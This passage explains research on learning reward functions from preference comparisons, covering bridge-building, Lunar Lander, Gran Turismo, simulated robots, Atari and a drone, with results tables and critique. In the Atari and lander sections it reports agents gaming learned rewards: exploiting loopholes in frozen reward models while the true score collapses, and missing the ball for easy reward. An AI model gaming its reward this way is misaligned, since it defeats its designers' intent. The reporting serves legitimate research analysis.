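El Amrani also argues that the two bonuses led the agent to build overcomplicated structures across small gaps. This explanation fits the full set of coefficients less well. Every block touches at least one other, so the agent never gains the 0.41 for Action without also losing at least 1.25 for Sides, and the two coefficients mean little separately. A plain block that doesn't narrow the gap receives −0.84. Even a block wedged between two opposing sides receives 0.41 − 2.50 + 1.56 = −0.53.

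The bonus for Opposing sides would still be a concern for a real bridge. It makes wedged blocks more attractive, and a person watching the simulation cannot see that they are hard to install. Vallat knew about the problem from thinking about how robots assemble blocks.

### How the trained agents performed

El Amrani tested each new agent over 100 episodes, always taking the action that the policy rated most probable. This is called greedy action choice. The returns use Vallat's reward, whichever reward the agent had trained on:

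| Reward used for training | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vallat's, hand-tuned | 6.03 | 100% |
| Linear, synthetic, random pairs | 6.17 | 100% |
| Linear, synthetic, disagreement | 6.05 | 100% |
| Linear, person | 5.00 | 100% |
| Convolutional, synthetic | −1.32 | 0% |

By this test, the learned linear rewards worked. The agent trained on the person's reward also finished every bridge, but its return was about a point lower. Under Vallat's reward, a block that touches one neighbour adds 0.25 if it narrows the gap and subtracts 0.15 if it doesn't. A one-point difference therefore corresponds to two or three blocks per bridge that should have narrowed the gap but didn't, or to about seven extra blocks.

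The linear rewards led to different results when agents sampled their actions, as they did during training. On gaps of 6 and 7, the agent with the hand-tuned reward succeeded about 90% of the time, while the agent with the reward learned from random pairs succeeded only about 60% of the time. The success rates differed this much even though the two rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and gave identical results when agents acted greedily.

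The gap looks smaller for a single decision. If a bridge takes seven blocks and one bad choice ruins it, a 90% success rate requires the right choice 98.5% of the time, and a 60% success rate requires it 93%. Both agents usually favoured a good action, but the one with the learned reward favoured it less strongly.

The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, limits how often the agent can be this decisive. It gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably and adjusts the bonus to keep average randomness above a target. El Amrani's target is about as random as taking one action 80% of the time and another 20%. An agent that random at every step would place seven correct blocks in a row only 21% of the time, so it has to act randomly mainly when several actions work. Vallat and colleagues observed that their agent became nearly deterministic on wide gaps and compensated by acting more randomly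 on narrow ones.

That may also explain the results with the person's reward. On the wider gaps, the agent trained on it did slightly better than those trained on synthetic comparisons, though not as well as the benchmark. On the narrow gaps it did worse. El Amrani attributes the worse results on narrow gaps to the bonuses for Action and Opposing sides, but an agent that moves its randomness from wide gaps to narrow ones would show the same pattern. The learned reward with the lowest cosine similarity produced the best results of any learned reward on the hardest bridges.

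The convolutional reward failed completely. Its run took 5 days and 8 hours, about twice as long as the linear one, and El Amrani thinks it needed many more episodes. It was also much harder to learn. The linear reward receives Success and Failure as ready-made features, so only their coefficients have to be fitted. The network had to learn from the positions of the blocks which structures were good, and it had tens of thousands of weights to fit with at most 400 answers. A single run with one network design can't separate these explanations.

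### One run of each

El Amrani had one graphics processor, ran most of the experiments only once, and urges caution about both the results and their explanations. A different random starting point could have changed the coefficients noticeably, because some were still rising or falling when the 20 rounds ended. In the run with random pairs, the coefficient on Success barely changed until round 10, probably because the agent had completed so few bridges that the comparisons contained little information about success. A second run could easily reverse the slight lead of the person's reward on wide gaps.

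The greedy test is also too easy to show which linear reward is best, since all of them scored 100%. The simulator is deterministic, so a greedy agent always builds the same way from the same starting position. The 100 episodes therefore cover only as many distinct cases as there were different support positions.

El Amrani could easily have made two useful comparisons by training one agent on Success and Failure alone and another on the random initial coefficients. If the agent with only Success and Failure had also reached 100%, that would show that this version of the task doesn't need the helpers, and learning them would have made little difference. The benchmark doesn't settle this because its reward included the helpers.

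The harder gaps, 6 and 7, also don't test whether a learned reward transfers to new tasks. El Amrani drew gaps from 1 to 7 and set the friction coefficient to 0.7 in every experiment, including while learning the reward, so the comparisons already covered these gaps.

El Amrani proposed a harder test with the friction lowered to 0.5. The bridge then slips off its supports at a gap of 7 unless the agent first builds a small tower on each support to increase the friction. Vallat's agents, trained with the hand-tuned reward at that friction, never bridged the gaps that required towers. El Amrani suggested that a convolutional reward learned from people might do better than any linear one, but didn't test this.

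The linear coefficients give some idea of the difficulty. A tower block earns no Closer bonus because it doesn't narrow the gap. Starting a seven-block bridge with one such block lowers the discounted return by 0.55 under Vallat's hand-tuned reward, 1.05 under the reward learned from random pairs and 0.90 under the reward learned from the person's preferences, so the learned rewards would discourage towers more. Even with the extra block, the finished bridge returns 3.4 under Vallat's reward, compared with −2.2 for failing at once, so that reward already ranks the two outcomes correctly. But it has no bonus that would lead an untrained agent to try a tower, and comparisons between attempts can't supply one until some attempt includes a tower.

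The reward is again written by hand in *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments* (Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho, 2026), a later paper on arches. The agent receives −1 if the structure collapses and otherwise a reward proportional to the target area that the new block covers. With only these two terms, there is little to tune. The agent learned a policy from this reward in simulation, and two real robot arms then used the policy to build an arch from 3D-printed blocks.

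## Do learned coefficients work better than ones people choose?

El Amrani trained one agent on each bridge-building reward, and most of the preference comparisons were synthetic. Muslimani and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated moon lander and a racing game, with several training runs for each reward. For the lander, they used a person's preference comparisons and also asked practitioners to set the coefficients.

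### Eleven people and eight coefficients

In Lunar Lander, a standard test environment, a craft starts near the top of the screen and must land on a pad between two flags. The reward has eight features. Four measure step-to-step changes in the craft's distance to the pad, speed, tilt and number of legs on the ground. The other four record use of the main engine, use of the side engines, a crash and a safe landing.

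One of the paper's authors acted as the expert and picked the better trajectory in 148 pairs of video clips, giving priority to landing on the pad. Eleven practitioners watched 15 of these pairs, drawn at random, and adjusted the coefficients until they were satisfied that the reward matched the expert's preferences. After each adjustment, they saw the new return of both trajectories in every pair. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC).

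Nobody trained an agent during the session because it would have taken too long. The participants therefore lacked the feedback that engineers usually use to tune coefficients, and they might have done much better with a few days and a computer to train agents on.

Muslimani and colleagues then trained five agents on each participant's final reward and counted how often they came down with at least one leg on the pad, over 125 episodes per reward. The table gives four of the eight coefficients:

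| Participant saw TAC? | Distance | Main engine | Crash | Safe landing | TAC | Landed on pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | −0.4 | −0.1 | −2 | 100 | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| No | −55.5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| No | 1 | 0.05 | −10 | 10 | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | −2,000 | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | −2 | −0.05 | −5 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
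| Yes | −1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Yes | 3 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | −10 | −0.05 | −25 | 78 | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | −100 | 0 | −50 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 for the group with TAC and 0.20 for the group without it. The difference was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) and not significant in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.08). The 0.20 average comes entirely from one participant's successes. The TAC group also reported a workload about 30% lower (p = 0.02), though they still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

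Some of the failures were sign errors. The distance feature is the change in distance from the pad, so a positive coefficient rewards the lander for flying away from it. Two participants chose a positive coefficient, and a third gave the lander a reward of 20 for crashing. These three reward functions had the lowest TACs of the eleven, and no agent trained on them ever landed on the pad.

Other failures are harder to spot. Two participants gave −1 to distance, −10 to a crash and 10 to a safe landing. Agents trained on one participant's reward always landed on the pad, while agents trained on the other's never did. The most obvious difference is that the failing reward subtracted 0.1 for every step on which an engine fired. Suppose a landing takes 200 steps with one engine firing at each, while an unpowered fall ends in a crash after 70. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the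 landing adds 1.4 and engine use subtracts 8.7, for a total of −7.3. The crash gives a total of −5.0, so the agent scores higher by switching off its engines and falling.

These figures leave out the smaller terms and may not fully explain the result. TAC didn't predict which reward would fail, since the failing one scored 0.68 and the successful one 0.62. Across the eleven participants, no reward with a TAC below 0.5 worked at all, and every reward above 0.7 worked at least some of the time. Of the four in between, two were nearly perfect and two were useless.

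So TAC is a reasonable way to throw out bad rewards before training. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses an alignment score this way on rewards written by a language model. TAC also doesn't need many judgements. In the earlier study of the Hungry-Thirsty task, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

### The same eight coefficients, learned

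Muslimani and colleagues fitted all eight coefficients to the full set of 148 comparisons, ten times with cross-entropy and ten times with Soft-TAC, the loss that gives little weight to answers the reward can't fit. They then trained one agent on each of the 20 learned rewards.

| Source of the coefficients | Number of rewards | TAC | Average landing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 10 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.70 |
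| Learned with cross-entropy | 10 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Participants who saw TAC | 6 | 0.42 to 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Participants who didn't | 5 | 0.24 to 0.68 | 0.20 |
| The environment's own reward | 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The difference between the two losses was not significant (p = 0.29). The gap between Soft-TAC and the participants who saw TAC was small, at 0.07, or about a third of its standard error. The gap between Soft-TAC and the participants without TAC was 0.50, about twice its standard error.

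The runs were more uneven than the averages suggest. The cross-entropy agents averaged 0.50 over ten runs with a standard error of 0.167, which is possible only if five agents landed on the pad every time and five never did. The five that failed didn't land elsewhere either. Some Soft-TAC agents did land off the pad, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.078).

All 20 learned rewards have the right sign on distance, crashes and safe landings, while three of the eleven participants did not choose all three signs correctly. The rough calculation for the falling lander, which assumes the two engines share the work equally, also gives landing a higher reward than crashing under all 20. An agent that crashes every time under such a reward has more likely failed to learn than learned the wrong goal. The check that Tien and colleagues used on their spinning arm could settle this by testing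 whether the learned reward scores a good lander's flights higher than the crashes.

### Two readings of the lander results

Learning may work about as well as people do. The participants and the fitting procedure used the same features and tried to satisfy the same expert, and the learned coefficients led to at least as many landings as the participants' own, without anyone making 40 or 50 adjustments. The comparison favours learning somewhat, since the fit used 148 pairs and each participant saw 15. The participants also had only the comparisons to work from, so they were fitting coefficients by eye instead of by gradient descent.

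The results can also be read as showing that learning fell well short of a good hand-designed reward. The environment's own coefficients produced perfect landings, and the learned ones fell short of that by about two and a half standard errors with Soft-TAC and three with cross-entropy. This happened even though the environment's coefficients agree with the expert on only about 81% of the pairs, compared with 90% or more for the learned ones. Someone who already has a reward that good would get worse landings by replacing it with a learned one.

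The two readings are compatible because the participants and the environment's designers had different jobs. The designers could choose coefficients that help an agent learn. The environment's reward gives a coefficient of −100 to each of the changes in distance, speed and tilt. Because these features are changes, they work much like potential-based shaping, except that the potential isn't zero at the end. Comparisons between complete flights can therefore show how much the expert cares about where the lander ends up, but not how strongly the reward should guide it there.

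The learned coefficients fit this explanation. In the environment's reward, the distance coefficient equals the safe-landing coefficient. In the 20 learned rewards, it is between 6% and 48% as large, so the lander gets relatively less reward for approaching the pad. But one participant set the distance coefficient at only 1% of the safe-landing coefficient and still got agents that landed 99% of the time, so weak guidance can't be the whole explanation.

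There was also only one expert, an author of the paper, whose main priority was touching down on the pad, which is also what the final test measured. If there had been several experts who disagreed, or one who cared mostly about fuel, both the learned rewards and the participants' rewards might have compared differently with the environment's own reward.

### One coefficient for speed

Gran Turismo 7 is a realistic racing game for the PlayStation. Its default reward in these experiments derives from one used to train an agent that beat human champions. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues describe the original reward in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They rewarded progress along the track and penalised leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. This made the agent fast but not competitive, because it could earn reward for progress by following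 a quick opponent without risking a collision. They then added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars, which turns negative when an opponent gains ground on the agent.

Wurman and colleagues had more trouble deciding how to penalise collisions. Racing stewards judge blame in context, and as the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team eventually penalised every collision regardless of fault, with extra penalties for those that were probably unacceptable.

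Muslimani and colleagues kept nearly all of this structure. To learn a fast driving style, they fitted only the coefficient on progress and left everything else at its default. The comparisons came from 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a 13.6 km track. A program, rather than a person, ranked the drives by lap time, which produced 1,429 pairs, or 93% of all possible pairs. Since the drives used 19 different cars, nearly all the pairs must compare different cars, so many of the labels probably reflect which car was quicker rather than which was driven better.

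The agents trained on each reward then drove alone in all 552 of the game's cars. There were six runs per reward:

| Reward | Coefficient on progress | Average lap time | Cars that failed to complete a lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Cars using the coefficient learned with Soft-TAC were 5.3 seconds a lap faster than cars using the default coefficient and 7.0 seconds faster than cars using one learned with cross-entropy, the usual method. Both differences were significant (p = 0.003). Cars using the cross-entropy coefficient were also slower than those using the default.

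Cross-entropy stalled, as in the earlier five-item example, because a few wrongly ranked pairs held the coefficient down. Its TAC of 0.965 means that about 25 of the 1,429 pairs were in the wrong order. If all the pairs differed equally in progress, the coefficient would stop rising once the model was 98.25% confident in each ranking. At that point, the 1,404 correct pairs would push it up by 0.0175 each and the 25 wrong pairs would push it down by 0.9825 each, a total of about 24.6 in each direction. The wrongly ranked pairs had little effect on Soft-TAC, so its coefficient kept rising.

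Minimizing cross-entropy gave a progress coefficient at which the model's confidence matched its accuracy, which is appropriate for predicting answers. But because the other coefficients were fixed, the size of the progress coefficient also determined how much speed was worth compared with, for example, staying on the track.

The comparisons don't really favour 7 over 0.5 either. Soft-TAC's TAC was 0.97, so the two learned rewards differ on only a handful of pairs. Its six runs ended with values from 3.94 to 8.20, all with the same TAC, which suggests that the value depended more on where the fit stopped than on the data. The higher value turned out to be good, but the comparisons hadn't identified it, whether they came from people or a stopwatch.

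Raising the progress coefficient from 1 to 7 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing every other term by seven. The penalties for hitting a wall or leaving the track therefore count for a seventh as much relative to progress. The time-trial results don't include how often the cars left the track. The training algorithm's small fixed bonus for unpredictable actions also weakens by the same factor. Training on the default reward with every coefficient multiplied by seven would show how much of the gain came from the weaker bonus alone.

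An engineer could also have found the faster setting by hand. Wurman and colleagues designed their reward for agents that each mastered one combination of car and track, and a single policy for 552 cars may need a different balance of reward terms. Only one coefficient has to be set, so trying 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 takes five training runs. The default is a fair baseline for leaving the reward unchanged, but a weak one for what hand tuning can achieve.

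### Aggressive and timid drivers

For driving style, Muslimani and colleagues learned two coefficients, for overtaking and collisions, and again left the rest fixed. They recorded 79 races by agents trained on varied versions of the hand-designed reward, grouped them by car, and ranked each group from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. In the main text, they write that the rankings followed behavioural indicators such as overtaking attempts, collisions and trips off the track. In the appendix, they describe domain experts doing the ranking. If the rankings were based on the indicators, the final test, which counts the same things, mainly checks whether the reward reproduced them.

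The trained agents started last and chased 19 of the game's built-in drivers for three laps. Muslimani and colleagues saved copies of each policy during training and picked the most aggressive or most timid ones for testing, under the default reward as well. The default therefore appears twice in the table, with nine runs per reward for aggressive driving and six for timid driving:

| | Aggressive: Soft-TAC | Aggressive: cross-entropy | Aggressive: default | Timid: Soft-TAC | Timid: cross-entropy | Timid: default |
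|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on overtaking | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on collisions | 0.06 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Collisions | 24.1 | 19.0 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Times off the track | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Final place (0 is first, 19 is last) | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 17.0 |

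The extra aggression didn't improve the agents' racing. Soft-TAC raised the overtaking coefficient more than fivefold, but the agents attempted no more overtakes than under the default (p = 0.58) and finished, if anything, slightly further back. They also hit other cars two and a half times as often. Both loss functions reduced the collision penalty to almost nothing. Wurman and colleagues had already found that removing collision penalties by hand makes an agent much more aggressive, and their test drivers and stewards judged those agents much too unsportsmanlike.

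Soft-TAC's aggressive agents left the track about twice as often as those trained with cross-entropy, a difference of about five standard errors. They also had more collisions, but the difference was only about one standard error.

The results for timid driving are clearer. Soft-TAC's timid agents attempted fewer overtakes, had fewer collisions, left the track less often and finished lower than the default agents, and all four differences were significant (p between 0.018 and 0.023). They were also more timid than the cross-entropy agents on every measure, but none of those differences was significant (p between 0.052 and 0.086).

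Some of the contrast between styles comes from selecting the most extreme policies. With the default reward, the policies researchers picked as aggressive had 9.3 collisions per race and those they picked as timid had 4.4, so selection alone roughly doubles the count. The Soft-TAC agents had 1.0 when timid and 24.1 when aggressive, a far larger difference than selection could explain.

The timid rewards conflict with the rankings they were fitted to. Their TACs run from −0.32 to −0.24, and a TAC of −0.27 means that a reward orders only about 43 of the 118 pairs correctly. The fit kept both coefficients between 0 and 15, so it could remove the reward for overtaking but couldn't penalise it. The other terms, including the reward for progress, stayed fixed. Together, these fixed terms probably still score the pushier races higher. Despite the negative TACs, the agents drove timidly, as intended,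 because a new agent responds to the heavier collision penalty whether or not the whole reward ranks old races correctly. TAC was also an unreliable guide in the lander, where a high value didn't guarantee a good agent.

None of this compares learned coefficients with ones a person chose to produce the same style, since nobody designed the default to be aggressive or timid. The obvious comparison is with the hand-modified rewards that produced the 79 races. The researchers already knew how to get varied driving styles by changing coefficients, and had to do so before there were any races to compare.

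Designers may not need to settle on one set of coefficients before training. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) give the agent the style coefficients as input and vary them from episode to episode. One trained policy then covers a range of styles, and the user picks a setting while the game is running. They trained an agent this way in Gran Turismo, with controls for overtaking, defending, aggressiveness and saving tyres or fuel. A negative coefficient on saving tyres made it drift through corners. Somebody still has to write the style features, but the user can see the effect of a setting immediately, which the eleven participants in the lander study couldn't.

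### From 19 cars to 552

Every Gran Turismo comparison came from the same 19 cars, which Muslimani and colleagues chose to cover the game's range from slow to fast. The policies were then trained with the learned rewards on all 552 cars and tested on the same 552, so no car in the test was new to them. The reward, however, had to generalise, because its coefficients were fitted to drives in only 19 cars and had to be a good training target for 533 others that handle differently.

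The learned part of the reward was one or two coefficients on quantities such as metres of progress or the squared difference in speed at a collision. These quantities mean much the same in any car, so the reward was unlikely to depend on quirks of the original 19. It could still have failed, for instance if powerful cars needed a much lower coefficient on progress to stay on the road. The lap times are also averages over all the cars, so some cars may have become slower. Moving beyond the original cars would be a much harder test for a neural-network reward that takes the car's raw state as input.

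Muslimani and colleagues also reused the speed reward on a second track, Lago Maggiore, which has more complicated corners and changes in elevation. They trained new agents there without collecting new comparisons. Average lap times were 135.9 seconds with Soft-TAC, 136.3 with the default and 137.4 with cross-entropy. The order is the same as on the original track, but Soft-TAC's lead over the default shrank from 5.3 seconds to half a second, or from about 2% of a lap to 0.4%.

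## Do neural-network reward models train agents as well as hand-written rewards?

For the lander and the racing cars, engineers had already chosen the features, and the comparisons were used only to set the coefficients. A neural-network reward model takes the agent's raw observation and action at each step and outputs a number, so engineers don't need to choose features. The fitting is otherwise the same.

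A drawback of neural-network reward models is that they have no coefficients to compare with hand-tuned ones. The network that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots has two layers of 64 units. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 measurements and 3 motors, that makes about 5,000 weights, none of which is the weight on speed or on falling. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every reward the same, so cosine similarity between two networks' weights means very little. Researchers can still compare how two networks rank trajectories, but accurate rankings don't guarantee good behavior. The arm that learned to spin had a reward model with 96.6% accuracy. The main test is therefore how the trained agent behaves, which most experiments score with the hand-written reward that the network is supposed to replace.

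### Eight robots and 700 comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried to train agents with learned rewards to do nearly as well as agents given the true reward, meaning the hand-written one that defines the task's score. They used eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to running on four legs. On each task, they trained agents on the true reward and on reward networks fitted to 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, with five runs each. They also did one run per task with 700 comparisons from people. Contractors who had read a short description of the goal made the comparisons for six tasks, and one of the researchers made them for the other two. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, so 700 took an hour or less.

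With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were at least half as effective as synthetic ones, and on some tasks equally effective.

That is surprising, because the true reward had supplied all the answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was slightly better shaped, since the fit gives positive reward to any behaviour that high reward usually follows. If people compare four-step clips of the warehouse robot, a clip that ends in a delivery wins, but the answer doesn't show which of the four steps made it better. The network therefore gives some reward to whatever tends to appear in winning clips, including the approach to the bay, so a new agent earns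 reward for approaching the bay before it has ever made a delivery.

The advantage was small, though, and shaping may not explain all of it. The researchers also gave agents trained on a learned reward a bonus for unpredictable actions, to help them explore as the reward changed. The tasks also suited a learned reward, because all eight true rewards are formulas with nothing more complicated than squares and products of the robot's measurements. A linear reward with those terms as features could have fitted them too.

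The robots did much worse when the researchers trained the network on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons between clips, probably because the totals varied so widely.

Human feedback had its clearest advantage on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run. Agents trained on people's comparisons did significantly better than agents trained on synthetic ones. The instructions told labellers to prefer a robot that was standing upright, then one whose body was higher, and to consider speed only as a tie-breaker. The hand-written reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The improvement therefore came from a priority that the researchers had written into the instructions, which is itself a form of reward design. A fairer comparison would have retuned the upright bonus in the hand-written reward.

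The same method taught Hopper to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. With another 800 comparisons, they taught a different robot to run on one leg. They thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for these behaviours, so the results are shown only in videos, with no score or hand-written reward for comparison. Still, people would most want a learned reward for behaviours like these, and an hour is less than a single training run takes for some of the robots whose rewards engineers tune by hand.

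### When players' instincts help and when they hurt

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents to play seven Atari games from screen images alone. Collecting 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours, which they priced at $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward in Pong and BeamRider. They came close more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never matched them in Breakout and Space Invaders. With 5,500 human comparisons, in one run per game, agents usually did as well as with synthetic ones or slightly worse. The agent trained on human comparisons never cleared the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

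Enduro, a driving game that scores the player for passing cars, was the exception. The agent trained on the labellers' answers beat the one trained on the game's score. An agent hardly ever passes a car by acting at random, so agents learned little from the score or from synthetic comparisons, but the labellers favoured any progress towards passing a car.

Part of that win depended on the learning algorithm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a different algorithm and reached 1,600 points on Enduro from synthetic comparisons alone, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 0. But on BeamRider the newer set-up scored 3,000 points and the older one 10,000. As with hand-tuned rewards, it is hard to separate the quality of the reward from how well it suits the algorithm.

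Ibarz and colleagues then added recordings of an expert playing each game. The agent first imitated the expert, and the reward model learned from up to 6,800 synthetic comparisons, plus some automatic ones that ranked the expert's play above the agent's. Average scores were:

| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
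| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward outperformed the true reward in two of nine games. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the two were not tested on equal terms, because the true reward gives feedback on every step, while the human comparisons covered less than 1% of what the agent did. Comparisons also give little information about the size of rewards, since a clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 are both simply preferred to a clip worth 10. In Seaquest, the network never learned how much more reward the agent gets for bringing divers to the surface than for continuing to shoot.

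Agents trained on people's comparisons did better than agents trained on synthetic ones in only one game, BeamRider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because people tried to coach them. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so agents could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. People also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons, which did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

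Rewarding what looks like progress helped agents learn Enduro but hurt training elsewhere. A person who compares clips is adding shaping terms to the reward without checking which policy would score highest under them, much like the engineers who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards the goal.

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from their best run on each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it. No game improved significantly. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found a loophole that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. Such loopholes didn't last while the reward model was still being updated, because annotators soon saw clips of them and marked them as bad. The researchers attribute some of the loopholes to the timing of the predicted rewards, which tracked the true score closely over 1,000 steps but only roughly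 over 25. Spreading reward over neighbouring steps can help an agent learn, but it also rewards some steps that lead to nothing.

### Hopper and Reacher, nine years later

More recent results on two of the original eight robots are much worse. Muslimani and colleagues, after their lander experiments, trained networks for Hopper and for Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. They fitted a separate network to each person's judgements, with ten runs per person, and averaged the final scores on the true reward:

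| Task | People | Learned with Soft-TAC | Learned with cross-entropy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Reacher | 7 | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |

The choice of loss made no significant difference on either task, but results sometimes differed significantly depending on whose preferences were used. With Soft-TAC, average Reacher scores ranged from −13.3 for one person to −48.4 for another.

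The judgements were originally ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) had people watch clips one at a time and grade them on a scale of their own choosing. Muslimani and colleagues turned every two clips with different grades into a comparison. Each person's ratings, about 120 for Hopper and 160 for Reacher, produced about 5,700 and 9,900 comparisons respectively. These totals are far larger than the 700 comparisons of 2017, but they draw on far fewer clips than the up to 1,400 that 700 separate comparisons can cover.

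The most likely reason for the shortfall is that nobody rated the new agents' behaviour. People rated only clips from an earlier agent, and they finished before training began. In the 2017 experiments, people kept comparing clips as the agent changed, and agents did poorly without those later comparisons. The Reacher scores fit this explanation. The agents trained on the learned rewards ended up with lower returns than the average rated clip, which scored −13.3, while the best clip scored −2.9. The agents had probably learned behaviour that the raters never saw and the networks scored too highly.

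When Kharyal and colleagues replaced the Reacher ratings with simulated ones based on the true reward, agents did only slightly better, so careless rating probably wasn't the main problem. The Reacher score also includes a penalty on torque, the turning force at the joints, which people can't see in a video. The simulated ratings took torque into account, so their small benefit limits how much this can explain. Torque did lower the score, though. The arm is never more than about 0.4 units from its target, so distance can subtract at most about 20 over a 50-step episode, and some of the −23.3 must come from torque. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their tasks because people can't see it, which made their version of Reacher better suited to learned rewards.

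For Hopper, the instructions and clips given to raters may matter more. The 2017 instructions put moving to the right first. The rating study's guidance gave the top grade to several hops in a row without falling and didn't mention speed, even though speed raises the true reward at every step. Its clips lasted at most 200 steps, while a full episode can last 1,000. The best clip had a return of 826, or more than 4 per step, so raters did see fast hopping, but they couldn't see whether the robot would stay up for another 800 steps.

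Clip length could also distort the learned reward. The worst clips were short because the robot fell over, so a network can rank many pairs correctly just by giving a fixed reward for every step. The best policy under such a reward is to stay upright, and standing still is the easiest way to do that. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for each step the robot stays up, so a robot that stood still for a whole episode would score about 1,000, close to the reported 1,011. The average alone can't show whether the robot stood still, since one that hopped quickly and fell after 300 steps could score the same.

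A different way of fitting the ratings helped on one task. Kharyal and colleagues draw one clip from each grade, rank the clips by predicted return, and penalise the gap between each clip's rank and its grade. Their Hopper agents averaged 1,410, about 400 higher than before but still far below the score with the true reward. Their Reacher agents averaged −27.7. El Amrani's convolutional reward for bridges did worse, never producing a bridge that stood.

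### A drone that flies loops

A powerloop is a full vertical loop, and a drone that flies one after another has to manage its thrust while upside down. At the University of Zurich, Merk and colleagues wrote this reward for it by hand:

r = 0.5 × (speed along a target circle) − 3 × (distance from the circle's plane) − 0.008 × (jerkiness of the rotation commands) − 0.0001 × (jerkiness of the thrust command)

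The speed term is capped, and jerkiness is the rapidly changing part of a command plus its square. Drifting one metre out of the plane reduces the reward by 3 per step, which cancels the reward for flying at 6 metres per second along the circle. As written, the formula has no term for distance from the circle within the plane, so a larger or smaller loop around the same centre can get the same reward at the same speed.

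Merk and colleagues first used this reward to answer 1,000 synthetic comparisons and fitted networks to the answers. Besides the ensemble loss and the exploration bonus, their full method restarts the worst network before each refit. They ran it on the drone and on a simulated two-legged walker, next to a standard method with the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the best average score during training over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

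| Training reward | Drone | Share of hand-written | Walker | Share of hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 100% | 930.7 ± 12.0 | 100% |
| Learned, full method | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 88.4% | 815.1 ± 43.3 | 87.6% |
| Learned, standard method | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 55.2% | 719.0 ± 9.3 | 77.3% |

Three runs on the drone are too few to show much. The gap between 100% and 88.4% is less than half a standard error, and the gap between 88.4% and 55.2% is about 1.4 standard errors. Without the restarts, the method scored 153.9, below the standard method, which is hard to explain except by luck or an interaction between the parts. Agents often got stuck after half a flip, so the average over three runs depends heavily on how many runs got past that point. The evidence is clearer on the walker, where the full method beat the standard one by nearly four standard errors and fell short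 of the hand-written reward by more than four.

The scoring also favours the hand-written reward, because all the agents are scored on it but the others train on an approximation of it. The 88.4% therefore measures how much of a known reward can be learned from 1,000 comparisons. If that reward were a poor measure of a good loop, a network that reproduced its errors perfectly would still help its agent score closer to 100%.

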